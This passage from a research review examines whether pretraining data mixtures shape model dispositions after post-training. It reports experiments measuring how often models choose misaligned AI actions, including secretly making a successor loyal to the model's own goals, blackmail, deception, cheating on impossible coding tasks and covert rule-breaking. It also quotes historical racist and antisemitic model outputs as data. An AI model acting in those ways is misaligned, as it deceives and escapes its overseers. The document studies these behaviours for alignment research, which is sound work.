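The pair also differs in more than period attitudes. All of the old text had to be transcribed from paper, and transcription errors slow learning considerably. In one test, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. A less capable model may give more incoherent answers, which could make its average stance look more moderate. The old corpus also has no forum threads or product pages, so the pair differs in register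 as well as period.

The 1930 cutoff is also imperfect. Some later text slipped past the date filter, so talkie-1930 learned about Roosevelt's New Deal, the United Nations and the division of Germany. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, gives the range of the training text as 1831 to 1930 and notes that the later decades are probably better represented. The model's moral verdicts are therefore a blend of a century of print rather than the opinions of 1930. When *Chronologic* tested models on writing in the style of a particular decade, talkie-1930 did better than an untuned GPT-4.1 but worse than the GPT-5 models.

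*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained two smaller models, with 107 and 349 million parameters, on Polish print from before 1918. Given a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued in the style of a newspaper column, and the smaller one produced the antisemitic stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. This is only one prompt, and it strongly signals a hostile kind of text. By the source-mixture formula, a modern model trained on enough such columns might continue it in much the same way, so the sample is poor evidence of the historical model's default stance.

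### Twelve moral verdicts

The most detailed evidence on talkie-1930's moral stance comes from *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether talking to a model of the past changes people's views of how moral the past was. As part of the experiment, 240 participants tried to predict a model's moral verdicts. Half were assigned talkie-1930 and half OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

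Yakura and colleagues turned 12 questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is". The other subjects included contraception, the death penalty, euthanasia, marriage between people of different races, sex before marriage and women in high political office. They asked each model for a one-word judgement and then a reason, sampling 25 answers per sentence plus one made with the most probable words. They generally chose a reference answer that took the side the model took most often.

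The two models gave opposite answers on 10 of the 12 subjects. The reference answers from talkie-1930 described spanking and the death penalty as "justifiable" and interracial marriage as "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage".

These verdicts sound like old print, but three design features make the count of 10 hard to interpret. Four of the questions came from a list that Yakura and colleagues ranked by how much public opinion had changed since the 1970s. They describe the whole set as contested positions, not a neutral sample of moral topics, so a random set would probably have produced less disagreement.

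GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of its 300 initial answers. Yakura and colleagues then restricted its first response to one of two sides, which was reasonable for a guessing game but turns neutral answers into agreement or disagreement. GPT-5.5 differs from talkie-1930 in size, post-training and nearly everything else, so the difference between their answers cannot be attributed to the pretraining text alone.

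Yakura and colleagues checked the historical model's verdicts against the earliest available polls. The verdicts matched the majority view on five of the eight Gallup questions, or five of seven without abortion, where the poll asked about a specific case. Coin flips would match at least five of eight about 36 percent of the time. The polls are an imperfect standard because the oldest dates from the mid-1930s and some from the 1960s, and because they surveyed the general public, while the corpus consists of what educated people published. Still, they provide little support for reading the verdicts as the public opinion of the period.

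### The version that gave the verdicts

Levine and colleagues released talkie-1930 as both a base model and a chat model, and it is unclear which one Yakura and colleagues used for the verdicts. In one appendix, Yakura and colleagues refer to the "instruction-tuned" system that participants used. In another, they write that the historical model "has no instruction tuning" and that when they told it to avoid circular reasoning, words from the instruction turned up in its answers. Both statements could be true if the base model wrote the reference answers in advance and the chat model handled the live conversations, but Yakura and colleagues do not say so.

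The difference matters because modern models helped to train the chat version. Levine and colleagues began with examples from old reference works, including etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used preference optimization, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging how well talkie-1930 followed instructions, and its average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They warn that AI feedback inevitably makes the model's behaviour less true to its period. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles after this process.

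Claude's task was to judge instruction-following, so any effect on moral stance would be a side effect. It would most likely make the model's moral verdicts more modern, because Claude may give lower ratings to answers it finds objectionable. If so, measurements of the chat version would understate how far the old text had moved the model's stance. But the etiquette manuals could have the opposite effect, because they consist largely of rules about what is proper. A model fine-tuned on them may condemn more than the newspapers and patents in its pretraining corpus would lead it to.

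### Comparing the twins

Comparing the two base models with each other would avoid these problems, and Yakura and colleagues suggest the web-trained twin as a closer control. No published study seems to have asked both models moral or political questions. Both are public, so the comparison would require no training. A researcher could give them the same unfinished sentences, sample a few hundred continuations of each, and report the shares that approve, disapprove and take no side. Twelve sentences are too few for a general claim about moral stance, so the test would need more, including some on subjects where opinion has hardly changed, such as theft or cruelty to animals. If the twins differed as much on theft as on contraception, the cause would probably be something other than changed attitudes, such as transcription errors.

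Even a large difference between the twins would produce only a small effect in a realistic mixture. Suppose talkie-1930 approves of spanking in 70 percent of its continuations and the twin in 30 percent. Under the source-mixture formula, with prompts that fit both kinds of text equally well, a model trained on 5 percent old text and 95 percent web text would approve in 0.05 × 70 + 0.95 × 30 = 32 percent. Detecting that two-point rise at three standard errors would take about 9,500 independent continuations from each model. Books and encyclopedias of any age make up less than 1 percent of Dolma, so the old text in ordinary corpora probably has an even smaller effect, except on prompts that read like an old book.

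## Whether differences made in pretraining survive post-training

A difference between two base models matters to users only if it carries over to the assistants built on them. A few teams have tested this by applying the same post-training to base models pretrained on different data. Most of them added synthetic text designed to produce a particular behaviour, so their results are better evidence about the effects of targeted text than about the effects of an ordinary change in the mixture.

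### Four models trained on different text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* compares four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differ in what their training data contain about AI systems. Each was pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of DCLM web text and midtrained on another 50 billion. The unfiltered model trained on the ordinary text. For the filtered model, the researchers deleted documents that matched a list of AI-related terms, about 9 percent of the pretraining text, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. For the other two, they added synthetic documents amounting to about 1 percent of the tokens. One set shows AI systems taking misaligned actions, which go against what the people responsible for them want, while the other shows AI systems facing similar choices and acting as those people would wish.

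The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 test questions from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it accept the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers gave the base models eight versions of each question, covering both orders of the answers, and began each version by telling the model that it was an AI.

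The article questions resembled the added text because, for each one, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind describing AI systems in similar situations. They generated no documents for the textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect extends beyond the scenarios in the training data.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations from Olmo 3's instruction data and DPO on about 260,000 pairs of answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. In the last column, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) described the assistant as "helpful, honest, and harmless". The last two rows are for extra models that got the synthetic stories only during midtraining.

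| Text about AI | Articles, base model | Textbook, base model | Articles, after post-training | Articles, after post-training, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Misalignment stories throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Alignment stories throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| Misalignment stories in midtraining | 67 | 60 | 45 | 42 |
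| Alignment stories in midtraining | 6 | 4 | 24 | 14 |

In the base models, the alignment stories had by far the largest effect of the four main treatments, and the effect was just as strong on the textbook questions as on the article questions. The misalignment stories raised the rate by six points on the article questions, but they affected the textbook questions only when the stories were added late in training.

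The filtered model is the most relevant to ordinary mixtures, because the researchers changed only natural text. The 14-point drop on article questions is large, but its cause is not entirely clear. The filter removed any document with terms such as "machine learning" or "neural networks", which included a lot of writing on science and software as well as stories about rebellious robots. The unfiltered model also had the strongest bias toward one answer position, and averaging over both answer orders moves a biased model's score toward 50 percent. If a model that would otherwise choose the misaligned action 31 percent of the time picked the first answer regardless of content on a fifth of the questions, its score would rise to 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 31, or about 35 percent. A bias of that size would account for four of the 14 points.

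The researchers also gave the models the TRAIT personality inventory, again telling them that they were AI systems. The base models barely differed on the Big Five traits. On the "dark" traits, the alignment stories lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, while the filtered model scored closer to chance, perhaps because it had learned little about how an AI is supposed to behave. Post-training removed most of these differences. These scores are the experiment's closest measure of tone, and they suggest that training text can strongly change how a model resolves a dilemma about AI without changing its general manner much.

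### What identical post-training left

Post-training narrowed the gap between the unfiltered model and the one given alignment stories from 36 points to 22, or to 24 with the system prompt, so about 60 to 70 percent of the difference survived. The gap between the unfiltered and filtered models shrank from 14 points to between 4 and 10, depending on which of four system prompts the researchers used.

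Without a system prompt, the gap narrowed by 14 points, about 10 of them because the unfiltered model improved. The other 4 came from the model given alignment stories, which got slightly worse, from 9 to 13 percent. The researchers attribute this decline to a mismatch in subject matter, since Olmo 3's safety data mostly cover toxic or dangerous requests, while the test concerns deception and power-seeking by an AI. If they are right, the difference survived in an area that post-training hardly covered, as the view that post-training only selects among dispositions predicts.

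The model given misalignment stories throughout pretraining ended up with a lower rate of misaligned choices than the unfiltered baseline, at 27 percent against 35. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target, much as toxic training data can make later detoxification work better. But the models given the same kind of stories late ended up worse than the baseline, at about 45 percent, so the explanation would have to apply only to early exposure. The researchers also can't explain why the rate for the model given the stories throughout had already fallen substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the share of misalignment stories in its data stayed the same. They trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so chance variation between training runs could have contributed.

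The researchers then trained the finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. None of the models drifted noticeably back toward their base models, as they should have if alignment elasticity applied here. For the model given misalignment stories throughout, a full return would have been a large change, from 27 percent back to 51.

### The same stories in a reasoning model

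In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested these stories on a much more capable model, about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The team took three copies of a pretrained model, trained one on alignment stories and another on misalignment stories, using 340 million tokens each, and left the third unchanged. All three then had the same reasoning training, with SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, code and question answering. The team left out safety training so that it could not mask or amplify the effect of the stories.

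On the two-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three chose the aligned action much more often. The gap was also smaller on the textbook questions than on the article questions.

The team also ran seven tests in which the models wrote free answers, including one for deceptive replies in realistic conversations and one for compliance with OpenAI's published rules on model behaviour. The model trained on alignment stories and the one trained on misalignment stories scored about the same on five of them. The alignment stories led to better behaviour on a test of blackmail, while the misalignment stories led to better results on a test of concern for human well-being. On every test, both models did at least as well as the model trained without stories. The team suggests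 that the stories may have worked by making AI misbehaviour a more prominent topic, however the AI in them behaved.

The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on agentic tasks, where the model acts over many steps and might cheat on an impossible programming problem or secretly break a rule.

### Why the two experiments may disagree

How closely the test resembles the training text explains much of the difference. In OpenAI's experiment, the same three models differed on questions like those in the stories but hardly at all on agentic tasks, so reasoning training can't have erased the effect altogether. *Alignment Pretraining* used only two-choice questions for its main measure because its models were too weak for agentic tasks. The two experiments may therefore agree where they overlap. Even within the earlier experiment, the effect on the same questions was much weaker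 when the researchers replaced the scenario documents with long fiction about kind and steadfast AI companions.

The type of post-training could matter too. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied this with an artificial task in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow a charter of fairness rules or pick the cheapest crew. They trained a base model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on general instructions, and finally on 8,192 example assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers and the same examples picked the cheapest crew 92 percent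 of the time.

The results so far fit the idea that pretraining-style text determines whatever the tuning examples leave open. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Measuring only the model's stated opinions would therefore have suggested that the pretraining difference had survived, even though it had nearly disappeared from the model's choices.

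Reinforcement learning weakened the effect even without conflicting examples. In another model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control after supervised tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. When a model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and the trading world is invented, but the comparison suggests one reason OpenAI's reasoning training might preserve less of a pretraining difference than the SFT and DPO in *Alignment Pretraining*.

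The effect of the amount of data is harder to assess. OpenAI used 340 million tokens. *Alignment Pretraining* spread 5.5 billion over the whole of training, but it also tried adding only 500 million at the very end. This cut the base model's misaligned choices from 45 percent to about 1 percent, and the assistant's rate was 15 percent. A similar amount can therefore strongly affect a small model, but it may be too little for a model with much more pretraining, and OpenAI does not give the size of its pretraining corpus. The two experiments differ in model size, amount of pretraining and type of post-training, so they cannot show which of these matters most.

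### A moral stance on animals

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) studies concern for animal welfare, a more familiar moral stance than those in the AI scenarios. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic reports presenting this concern as normal and sensible, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On their 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, the first copy scored 76.8 percent and the second 40.4 percent.

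They then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 percent. After 5,000 they were 52.2 and 51.7 percent, a difference that was no longer significant. Since commercial post-training uses many more examples, Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that values added through documents may need active protection.

The result is weaker than it looks because both copies had trained on text in favour of animals, so their scores could converge if both had lost the stance or if both had kept some of it. The second copy's score also rose by 11 points during training on unrelated instructions, so the test evidently measures skill at answering questions as well as compassion. In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a better control, a model trained on documents about urban density. The model trained on animal documents showed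 more compassion toward humans than the control did, and the difference remained significant after instruction tuning.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh added the documents to a model that was already an assistant, while *Alignment Pretraining* added them to base models. They suspect that this difference in training order explains the different results. If they are right, that is a good reason not to treat continued training of an assistant as a stand-in for changing the pretraining mixture.

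### Moral reflections from the start of pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* found mixed results on timing. After post-training, the assistants chose misaligned actions 13 percent of the time when alignment stories ran throughout pretraining, 24 percent when the stories came in midtraining and 15 percent when they came at the very end. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tests timing with tighter control. A language model wrote first-person reflections on about 10 percent of the pretraining documents, assessing each document's content against a written set of values, the constitution. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55 percent to the training text. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless.

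The team trained one set of 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and another set of 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. In each set, one model got the reflections throughout pretraining, one got the same reflections only in midtraining, and one got none. The first two models in each set trained on the same tokens overall and differed only in when the reflections appeared. All the models then went through the same SFT on 300,000 conversations.

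In the larger set, the model with early reflections made the risky choice in moral dilemmas about AI 18 points less often than the model with none. When the team ranked the values behind the models' choices, truthfulness and justice came first for the early version, and learning and creativity came first for the others. The late version hardly differed from the model with no reflections on these measures. In the smaller set, the early version's advantage on the dilemmas was only about two points and all the models had similar priorities, so the small experiment alone would have suggested that the reflections had almost no effect on moral choices.

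All the versions with reflections also resisted attempts to obtain harmful answers better than those without. Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones here, so timing doesn't affect every trait the same way.

The answers used for "identical SFT" came from the same generator as the text added in pretraining, followed the same constitution and contained the same kind of first-person reflection. When the team used the original answers from public datasets instead, the early version lost its advantage on the moral dilemmas. Its advantage in following the constitution depended much less on the match between the tuning answers and the pretraining text. In the larger models, the chat format made little difference. The values added in pretraining therefore affected choices in unfamiliar dilemmas only when post-training elicited them.

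The same SFT had a larger effect on a model whose pretraining had prepared it. Post-training did not simply overwrite the difference, since the models still differed after all of them got the same matching answers. But the difference did depend on post-training, since it appeared only with those answers.

Another test shows more directly that some content can survive post-training. The team removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited that article at 21 percent of its usual rate on average, while the model without reflections never did. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened the values of all the models, but the early versions stayed ahead. The team did not test reinforcement learning, which weakened the effect of the charter documents in the experiment by Baines and colleagues.

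### Differences that appear only later

Two models can also look the same after SFT and then diverge. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and continued it in six directions for 500 million tokens each. The six final windows, as they call them, contained:

- educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu
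- web pages from DCLM
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic textbooks and lessons
- discussions of how AI should behave
- safety text, meaning harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and criticism of them

All six models then had the same SFT and the same DPO, which rewarded generally helpful answers. Lu and colleagues measured how often each model refused harmful requests, R, before and after DPO, and defined the erosion of refusal as

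E = R(after SFT) − R(after DPO).

After SFT, the FineWeb-Edu model refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety-text model 88.2 percent. DPO lowered these rates by 32.2 and 24.0 points, to about 57 and 64 percent, which put the safety-text model ahead. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task also reduced refusals more in the FineWeb-Edu model (16.9 points) than in the safety-text model (6.1 points), although both learned the task equally well.

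This study unusually included ordinary pretraining sources. Replacing FineWeb-Edu pages with DCLM pages or mathematics did not protect refusal, and the discussions of AI conduct had no consistent effect. The synthetic lessons were a partial exception. After DPO, the model trained on them was not significantly different overall from the safety-text model, although the protection was strong on one set of requests and weak on another. This hints that text unrelated to safety can change how a model responds to later training. But the three runs behind each figure repeat only SFT and DPO, so the result for synthetic lessons depends on a single run of the final window. Lu and colleagues reproduced the contrast between safety text and web text in a second model family.

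Erosion was also greater when safety text came before a window of DCLM pages instead of after it, rising from 3, 25 and 35 points to 13, 44 and 51 on the three sets of harmful requests. This seems to conflict with *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, where early text changed moral choices and late text did not. The results are compatible if refusal depends mainly on recent training and broader values depend mainly on long exposure. That would also fit the second study's finding that late reflections were enough to protect against harmful requests. The experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this explanation.

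The protection from safety text shrank as the window became a smaller part of training. It was 9.1 points when the window equalled about 1 percent of the preceding tokens, 3.0 points at 0.1 percent and 0.5 points at 0.0125 percent. The 3.0-point result varied so much between runs that the true effect could be zero. Olmo 3's midtraining is large by this measure, since its 100 billion tokens equal about 1.7 percent of the 5.9 trillion before them. Changing a tenth of the midtraining mix would involve tokens equal to only 0.17 percent, and any effect might be hard to detect at that level.

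Lu and colleagues also looked for differences in personality, values and sycophancy. The direction of these results changed with the scoring method, and the team treats them as null. Their final windows changed how easily a model lost one trained behaviour, but showed no sign of changing its character more broadly.

### From targeted text to encyclopedic text

These experiments show that a difference in pretraining data can survive identical post-training. They are a poor guide to how much would survive if a developer raised the share of encyclopedic text, because the added documents described or demonstrated how an AI assistant should behave, which encyclopedia entries rarely do. The connection to the assistant seems to matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents about compassion worked better when they presented it as a trait of AI assistants. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*,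 third-person reflections did little for constitution-following, although they covered the same documents. An encyclopedia entry on rent control doesn't mention an assistant and isn't written in the first person, so nothing in it connects its detached manner to the character that post-training will develop.

An ordinary change of mixture has the advantage of altering more of the corpus than the synthetic documents did. Raising encyclopedic text from 5 to 20 percent of a corpus changes 15 percent of the tokens, compared with about 1 percent in *Alignment Pretraining*. It could also affect the model's manner across many subjects, while the AI stories covered a narrow set of dilemmas. No experiment has tested whether changing more tokens can make up for using text that has less to do with the assistant.

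The closest evidence from natural text is the filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining*, which kept 30 to 70 percent of its difference from the unfiltered model. The fraction is probably lower for tone and hedging, because post-training covers them much more thoroughly than the dilemmas in that test. Even when the tuning data don't cover a policy stance, a small amount of contrary data may be enough to reverse it, as the 164 examples in the trading task suggest.

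A difference that only partly survives post-training is also much harder to measure. In the earlier hedging example, about 3,000 continuations per model were enough to detect a fall from 19 to 16 percent. If post-training shrank that three-point difference to one point, and the overall rate of hedging stayed similar, detecting it would take about 26,000 continuations per model.

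## Why the two causes are rarely separated, and a design that would separate them

Most comparisons of language models use finished products, which differ in both pretraining data and post-training. Suppose one company's assistant hedges 12 percent of its claims and another's hedges 4 percent. The companies pretrained on different text, wrote different example answers and rewarded different behaviour, so the gap could come from either stage or both. Comparing a company's new model with its previous one rarely helps, because developers tend to revise both stages between releases.

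Post-training is easier to study alone, because many developers release a base model along with the assistant they built from it. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) used such pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families to see how much post-training narrows the range of stories a model tells. The two models in each pair share an architecture and pretraining data, so post-training explains any difference between them. Developers have little commercial reason to make the opposite kind of pair, with identical post-training and different pretraining data, so evidence about post-training is easier to collect, which is partly why there is more of it.

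### Undisclosed mixtures

If researchers knew the mixtures behind many models, they could at least look for patterns across them. In an October 2026 audit, *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models, from 17 families, against 24 requirements for describing pretraining. The average entry met 8.9 of them. The 27 entries with public weights but little else averaged 5.2, and the 14 with public training code and data averaged 16.1.

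Of the 41 entries, 37 met the requirement on data size, but only three met the requirement on how the corpus divides into domains. None of those three was among the 27 entries that mainly offer weights. Later releases were not reliably better documented, as the score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons of successive releases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. The Llama 1 report names its data sources and gives the sampling proportion of each, but later Llama reports give only broader categories.

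The scores understate what a determined researcher can find out. OLMo 2 got no credit for domain composition, although anyone can download its data and measure the composition. But the training data for the models most people use isn't available to download. Ettinger and colleagues describe the same problem in research on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, where the leading open work started from models with undisclosed pretraining and midtraining data. This makes it hard to study how that data affects the outcome.

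### The price of another mixture

Researchers who train their own models know the mixture, but each training run is expensive. Each pretraining run in *Alignment Pretraining*, the experiment with text about AI systems, took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. Training on two mixtures with three random seeds each would take about 120,000 GPU-hours, or about $210,000 at that team's cost per model. The team says it didn't repeat any run because of the cost.

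Nearly all of this money goes to pretraining. The team's SFT covered about 4 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the 550 billion that came before it. Pretraining on a second mixture is therefore expensive, but applying a second post-training recipe to an existing base model is not. The team has released its models, so another group could put all four main base models through a new recipe for a small fraction of the original cost.

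### Assistant text inside the pretraining corpus

Even a researcher who controls both pretraining and post-training may not have separated their effects, because post-training data has entered pretraining corpora, most directly when developers include it on purpose. Springer and colleagues, for example, also pretrained their own models on a mixture of 59.85 billion tokens, of which 5.75 billion (9.6 percent) came from "Tulu_Flan", a source of instructions with answers. They then tuned these models on about 939,000 conversations, about 90,000 of which also came from the FLAN collection.

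Their largest model trained on 50 billion tokens, including about 4.8 billion tokens of instruction data if the proportions held. If post-training cut each conversation off at the stated limit of 512 tokens, it used at most 480 million tokens. Under these assumptions, the "base" model saw at least ten times as much instruction text before post-training as during it.

This can distort a mixture ablation that isn't about instructions. Wikipedia makes up 6 percent of the same mixture. If a researcher raised it to 20 percent and shrank everything else in proportion, the instruction data would fall from 9.6 to 8.2 percent. The model trained on more Wikipedia text would also be trained on about 15 percent less instruction data, and either change could affect its tone. The researcher can avoid this by holding the share of instruction data constant, or removing it from both mixtures, and taking the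 extra Wikipedia tokens from the other sources.

Synthetic documents are another route. Post-trained models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote both the aligned and the misaligned AI stories for *Alignment Pretraining*, so the stories' shared style should largely cancel when the models trained on them are compared. It doesn't cancel in a comparison with the unfiltered model, which wasn't trained on any of the stories. Held lists agent traces (logs of AI systems working through tasks) among the open datasets in the pool for Marin, an open project to train language models.

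Filters have a less visible effect. The DCLM filter was trained on instruction data and the FineWeb-Edu filter on a tuned model's ratings, so both may favour pages that read like an assistant's answers, even when people wrote them. DCLM text makes up 40 percent of Springer and colleagues' mixture. A corpus filtered only by hand-written rules, such as RefinedWeb, avoids this problem.

The last route is the web itself, where people now publish chatbot-written text. Its share of a crawl is hard to measure because the pages seldom carry a label, and a detector that looks for an assistant's style will also flag people who write that way. Pages crawled before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contain none of its output, so as a rough test, a researcher could train matching models on older and newer crawls, with the same filter, and compare their tone and hedging. The topics of the web also changed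 over those years, so the difference between the models would put an upper limit on the effect of chatbot text without isolating it.

### Crossing mixtures with recipes

A factorial design tests every combination of two or more factors. Here the factors are the mixture and the post-training recipe. Researchers pretrain several base models on each mixture, with different random seeds, and put every base model through every recipe. They can then describe each assistant's score as

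score = mean + mixture + recipe + interaction + noise.

The mixture term is how far models with a given mixture differ from the overall mean, averaged over all recipes. The recipe term is how far models with a given recipe differ from that mean, averaged over all mixtures. The interaction is whatever a particular combination adds beyond those two terms. It matters most for this question because it shows whether the effect of the mixture depends on the post-training that follows.

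The numbers in this table are invented. They give the percentage of hostile answers to neutral prompts. Recipe A rewards polite answers on every subject, while recipe B consists only of maths and coding exercises.

| Mixture | Base model | After recipe A | After recipe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More forum text | 30% | 4% | 20% |
| More encyclopedic text | 18% | 4% | 12% |
| Gap | 12 points | 0 points | 8 points |

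The four assistants average 10 percent. Those with more forum text average 12 percent and the others 8, so the mixture term is +2 for the first group and −2 for the second. The recipe term is −6 for A and +6 for B. For the assistant with more forum text and recipe B, these add up to 10 + 2 + 6 = 18 percent. Its actual figure is 20 percent, so the interaction term is +2.

A team that used only recipe A would conclude that post-training erases the mixture's effect, while a team that used only recipe B would conclude that most of it survives. Both would be right about their own recipe, but the average gap of four points between the mixtures doesn't match the gap under either one.

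The same table shows how comparing released models can mislead. If one company combined forum text with recipe B and another combined encyclopedic text with recipe A, their assistants would differ by 16 points, and nobody could tell how much of the gap came from the text and how much from the recipe. If the companies had swapped recipes, the assistant with more forum text would be the more polite one, at 4 percent against 12.

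Whether Recipe B partly removes the gap also depends on the scale. The difference falls from 12 points to 8, but the forum model gives 1.67 times as many hostile answers as the other model both before and after. A study should therefore report the ratio or the odds along with the difference.

Each mixture needs several training runs with different seeds, because runs on the same mixture also differ. Suppose the hostile share varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each assistant writes 3,000 answers. With one run per mixture, the standard error of the eight-point gap after recipe B is about 3.0 points, and sampling a million answers would reduce it only to 2.8. Three runs per mixture would reduce it to 1.7. With only one run per mixture, the researchers also could not estimate the variation between runs, so they could not calculate these standard errors from their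 own data.

The interaction is easier to estimate than the mixture's effect. If a base model happens to come out rather hostile, and this raises its score by a similar amount after both recipes, subtracting one score from the other removes the excess. Researchers can then compare these differences between mixtures. This works only if they apply both recipes to the same base models instead of training new ones for each recipe.

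*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports an interaction of this kind. Moral reflections added from the start of pretraining reduced risky choices only when the tuning answers matched them. But with matching SFT data, the models with early reflections kept their lead on moral dilemmas at every share of safety examples tested, from 0 to 60 percent. So a pretraining difference can depend heavily on one feature of the tuning recipe and very little on another.

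Springer and colleagues filled three of the four cells in a similar design. Their method adds short tags about topic and setting to the pretraining text, then tunes the model without changing how it predicts tags. They measured the variety of the model's stories as entropy, which is higher when characters, places and genres vary more. For the 1-billion-parameter model, entropy was 6.64 with ordinary pretraining and tuning, 7.06 with ordinary pretraining and a version of the new tuning, and 7.67 with the full method. The missing cell is tagged pretraining followed by ordinary tuning. Without it, we can't tell whether tagged pretraining would add the same 0.61 under any tuning method or whether the gain depends on the new tuning.

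A useful experiment on ordinary sources would have at least three mixtures: a baseline, one with more encyclopedic text, and one with the same amount of another kind of text added, such as news. The third would show whether the encyclopedic text matters or whether any cut to the remaining sources has the same effect. Three seeds per mixture and three post-training recipes per base model would produce nine base models and 27 assistants. At the small scale proposed earlier for testing hedges, the pretraining would take about 760 GPU hours, far less than one run in *Alignment Pretraining*.

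### Many small runs instead of a few large ones

Another way to save money is to train hundreds of tiny models on different mixtures and fit a regression. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *REGMIX*, trained 512 models of 1 million parameters on random mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile, which took about 2 percent of the computation for one 1-billion-parameter model. In its simplest form, their regression is

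y = ω₀ + ω₁x₁ + … + ωₙxₙ + ε,

where x_i is the share of source i, ω_i is its estimated effect, ε is the error and y is the quantity to predict, in this case the loss on web text. A more flexible version based on decision trees ranked 64 unseen mixtures for 1-billion-parameter models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The method relies on the assumption that the best mixture for a tiny model is also the best for a large one.

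Marin's researchers did the same in 2026 with just over 1,000 runs, using benchmark scores as y. To study a disposition, they could give every proxy model the same neutral prompts and use the share of hostile outputs or the rate of first-person hedges as y. They would need the trained models for this, because the benchmark scores don't measure tone.

Many runs can make up for noise in each one. Suppose the encyclopedic share varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, independently of the other sources, and the hostile share has an error of 2.5 points in each run. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of the slope is 2.5 / (5 × √1000), or about 0.016. The estimated effect of raising the encyclopedic share by 15 points would have a standard error of 0.24 points. The true error would be larger, because mixture weights have to add up to 100 percent and are therefore correlated.

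Marin's 200 buckets are a poor fit for this purpose, though. They combine 40 topics with five quality bands, so a forum thread about rent and an encyclopedia entry about rent could fall into the same bucket. A regression on the bucket weights could show that pages about politics make a model more hostile, but it couldn't show whether forum threads do. Buckets defined by register would be more useful.

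Very small models may also lack the behaviour in question. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the 64 larger models scored between 32.4 and 33.9 percent on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about people's feelings and motives. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33 percent. The mixture seemed to have no effect because none of the models could do the task. On Lambada, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, their scores ranged from 18.9 to 33.5 percent. Tests on million-parameter models might likewise show how the mixture affects hedge words and insults, which depend on local phrasing, but not how it affects moral stance, because models that small may not answer questions about rent caps consistently.

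Small models can tell us more if we compare the probabilities they give to two versions of a sentence, such as "Rent caps may reduce supply" and "Rent caps reduce supply", instead of asking them for coherent text. This measure is closer to the loss that Liu and colleagues predicted so well. We don't know whether the mixtures would rank the same way in larger models, and there are reasons for doubt. The early reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* clearly improved choices in moral dilemmas only in the larger experiment. The recipe's effect can also change with size. Springer and colleagues found that larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger assistants told less varied ones.

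### Attribution by region of the corpus

Training-data attribution estimates which documents contributed to a finished model's output, so it requires no new pretraining. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied it to Olmo 3 7B and Dolma 3 in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. Scores for single documents are too noisy to interpret, so they sorted documents into 24 topics and 24 formats and averaged the scores within each of the 576 topic-format bins. They sampled up to 10,000 documents per bin, about 5.7 million in all.

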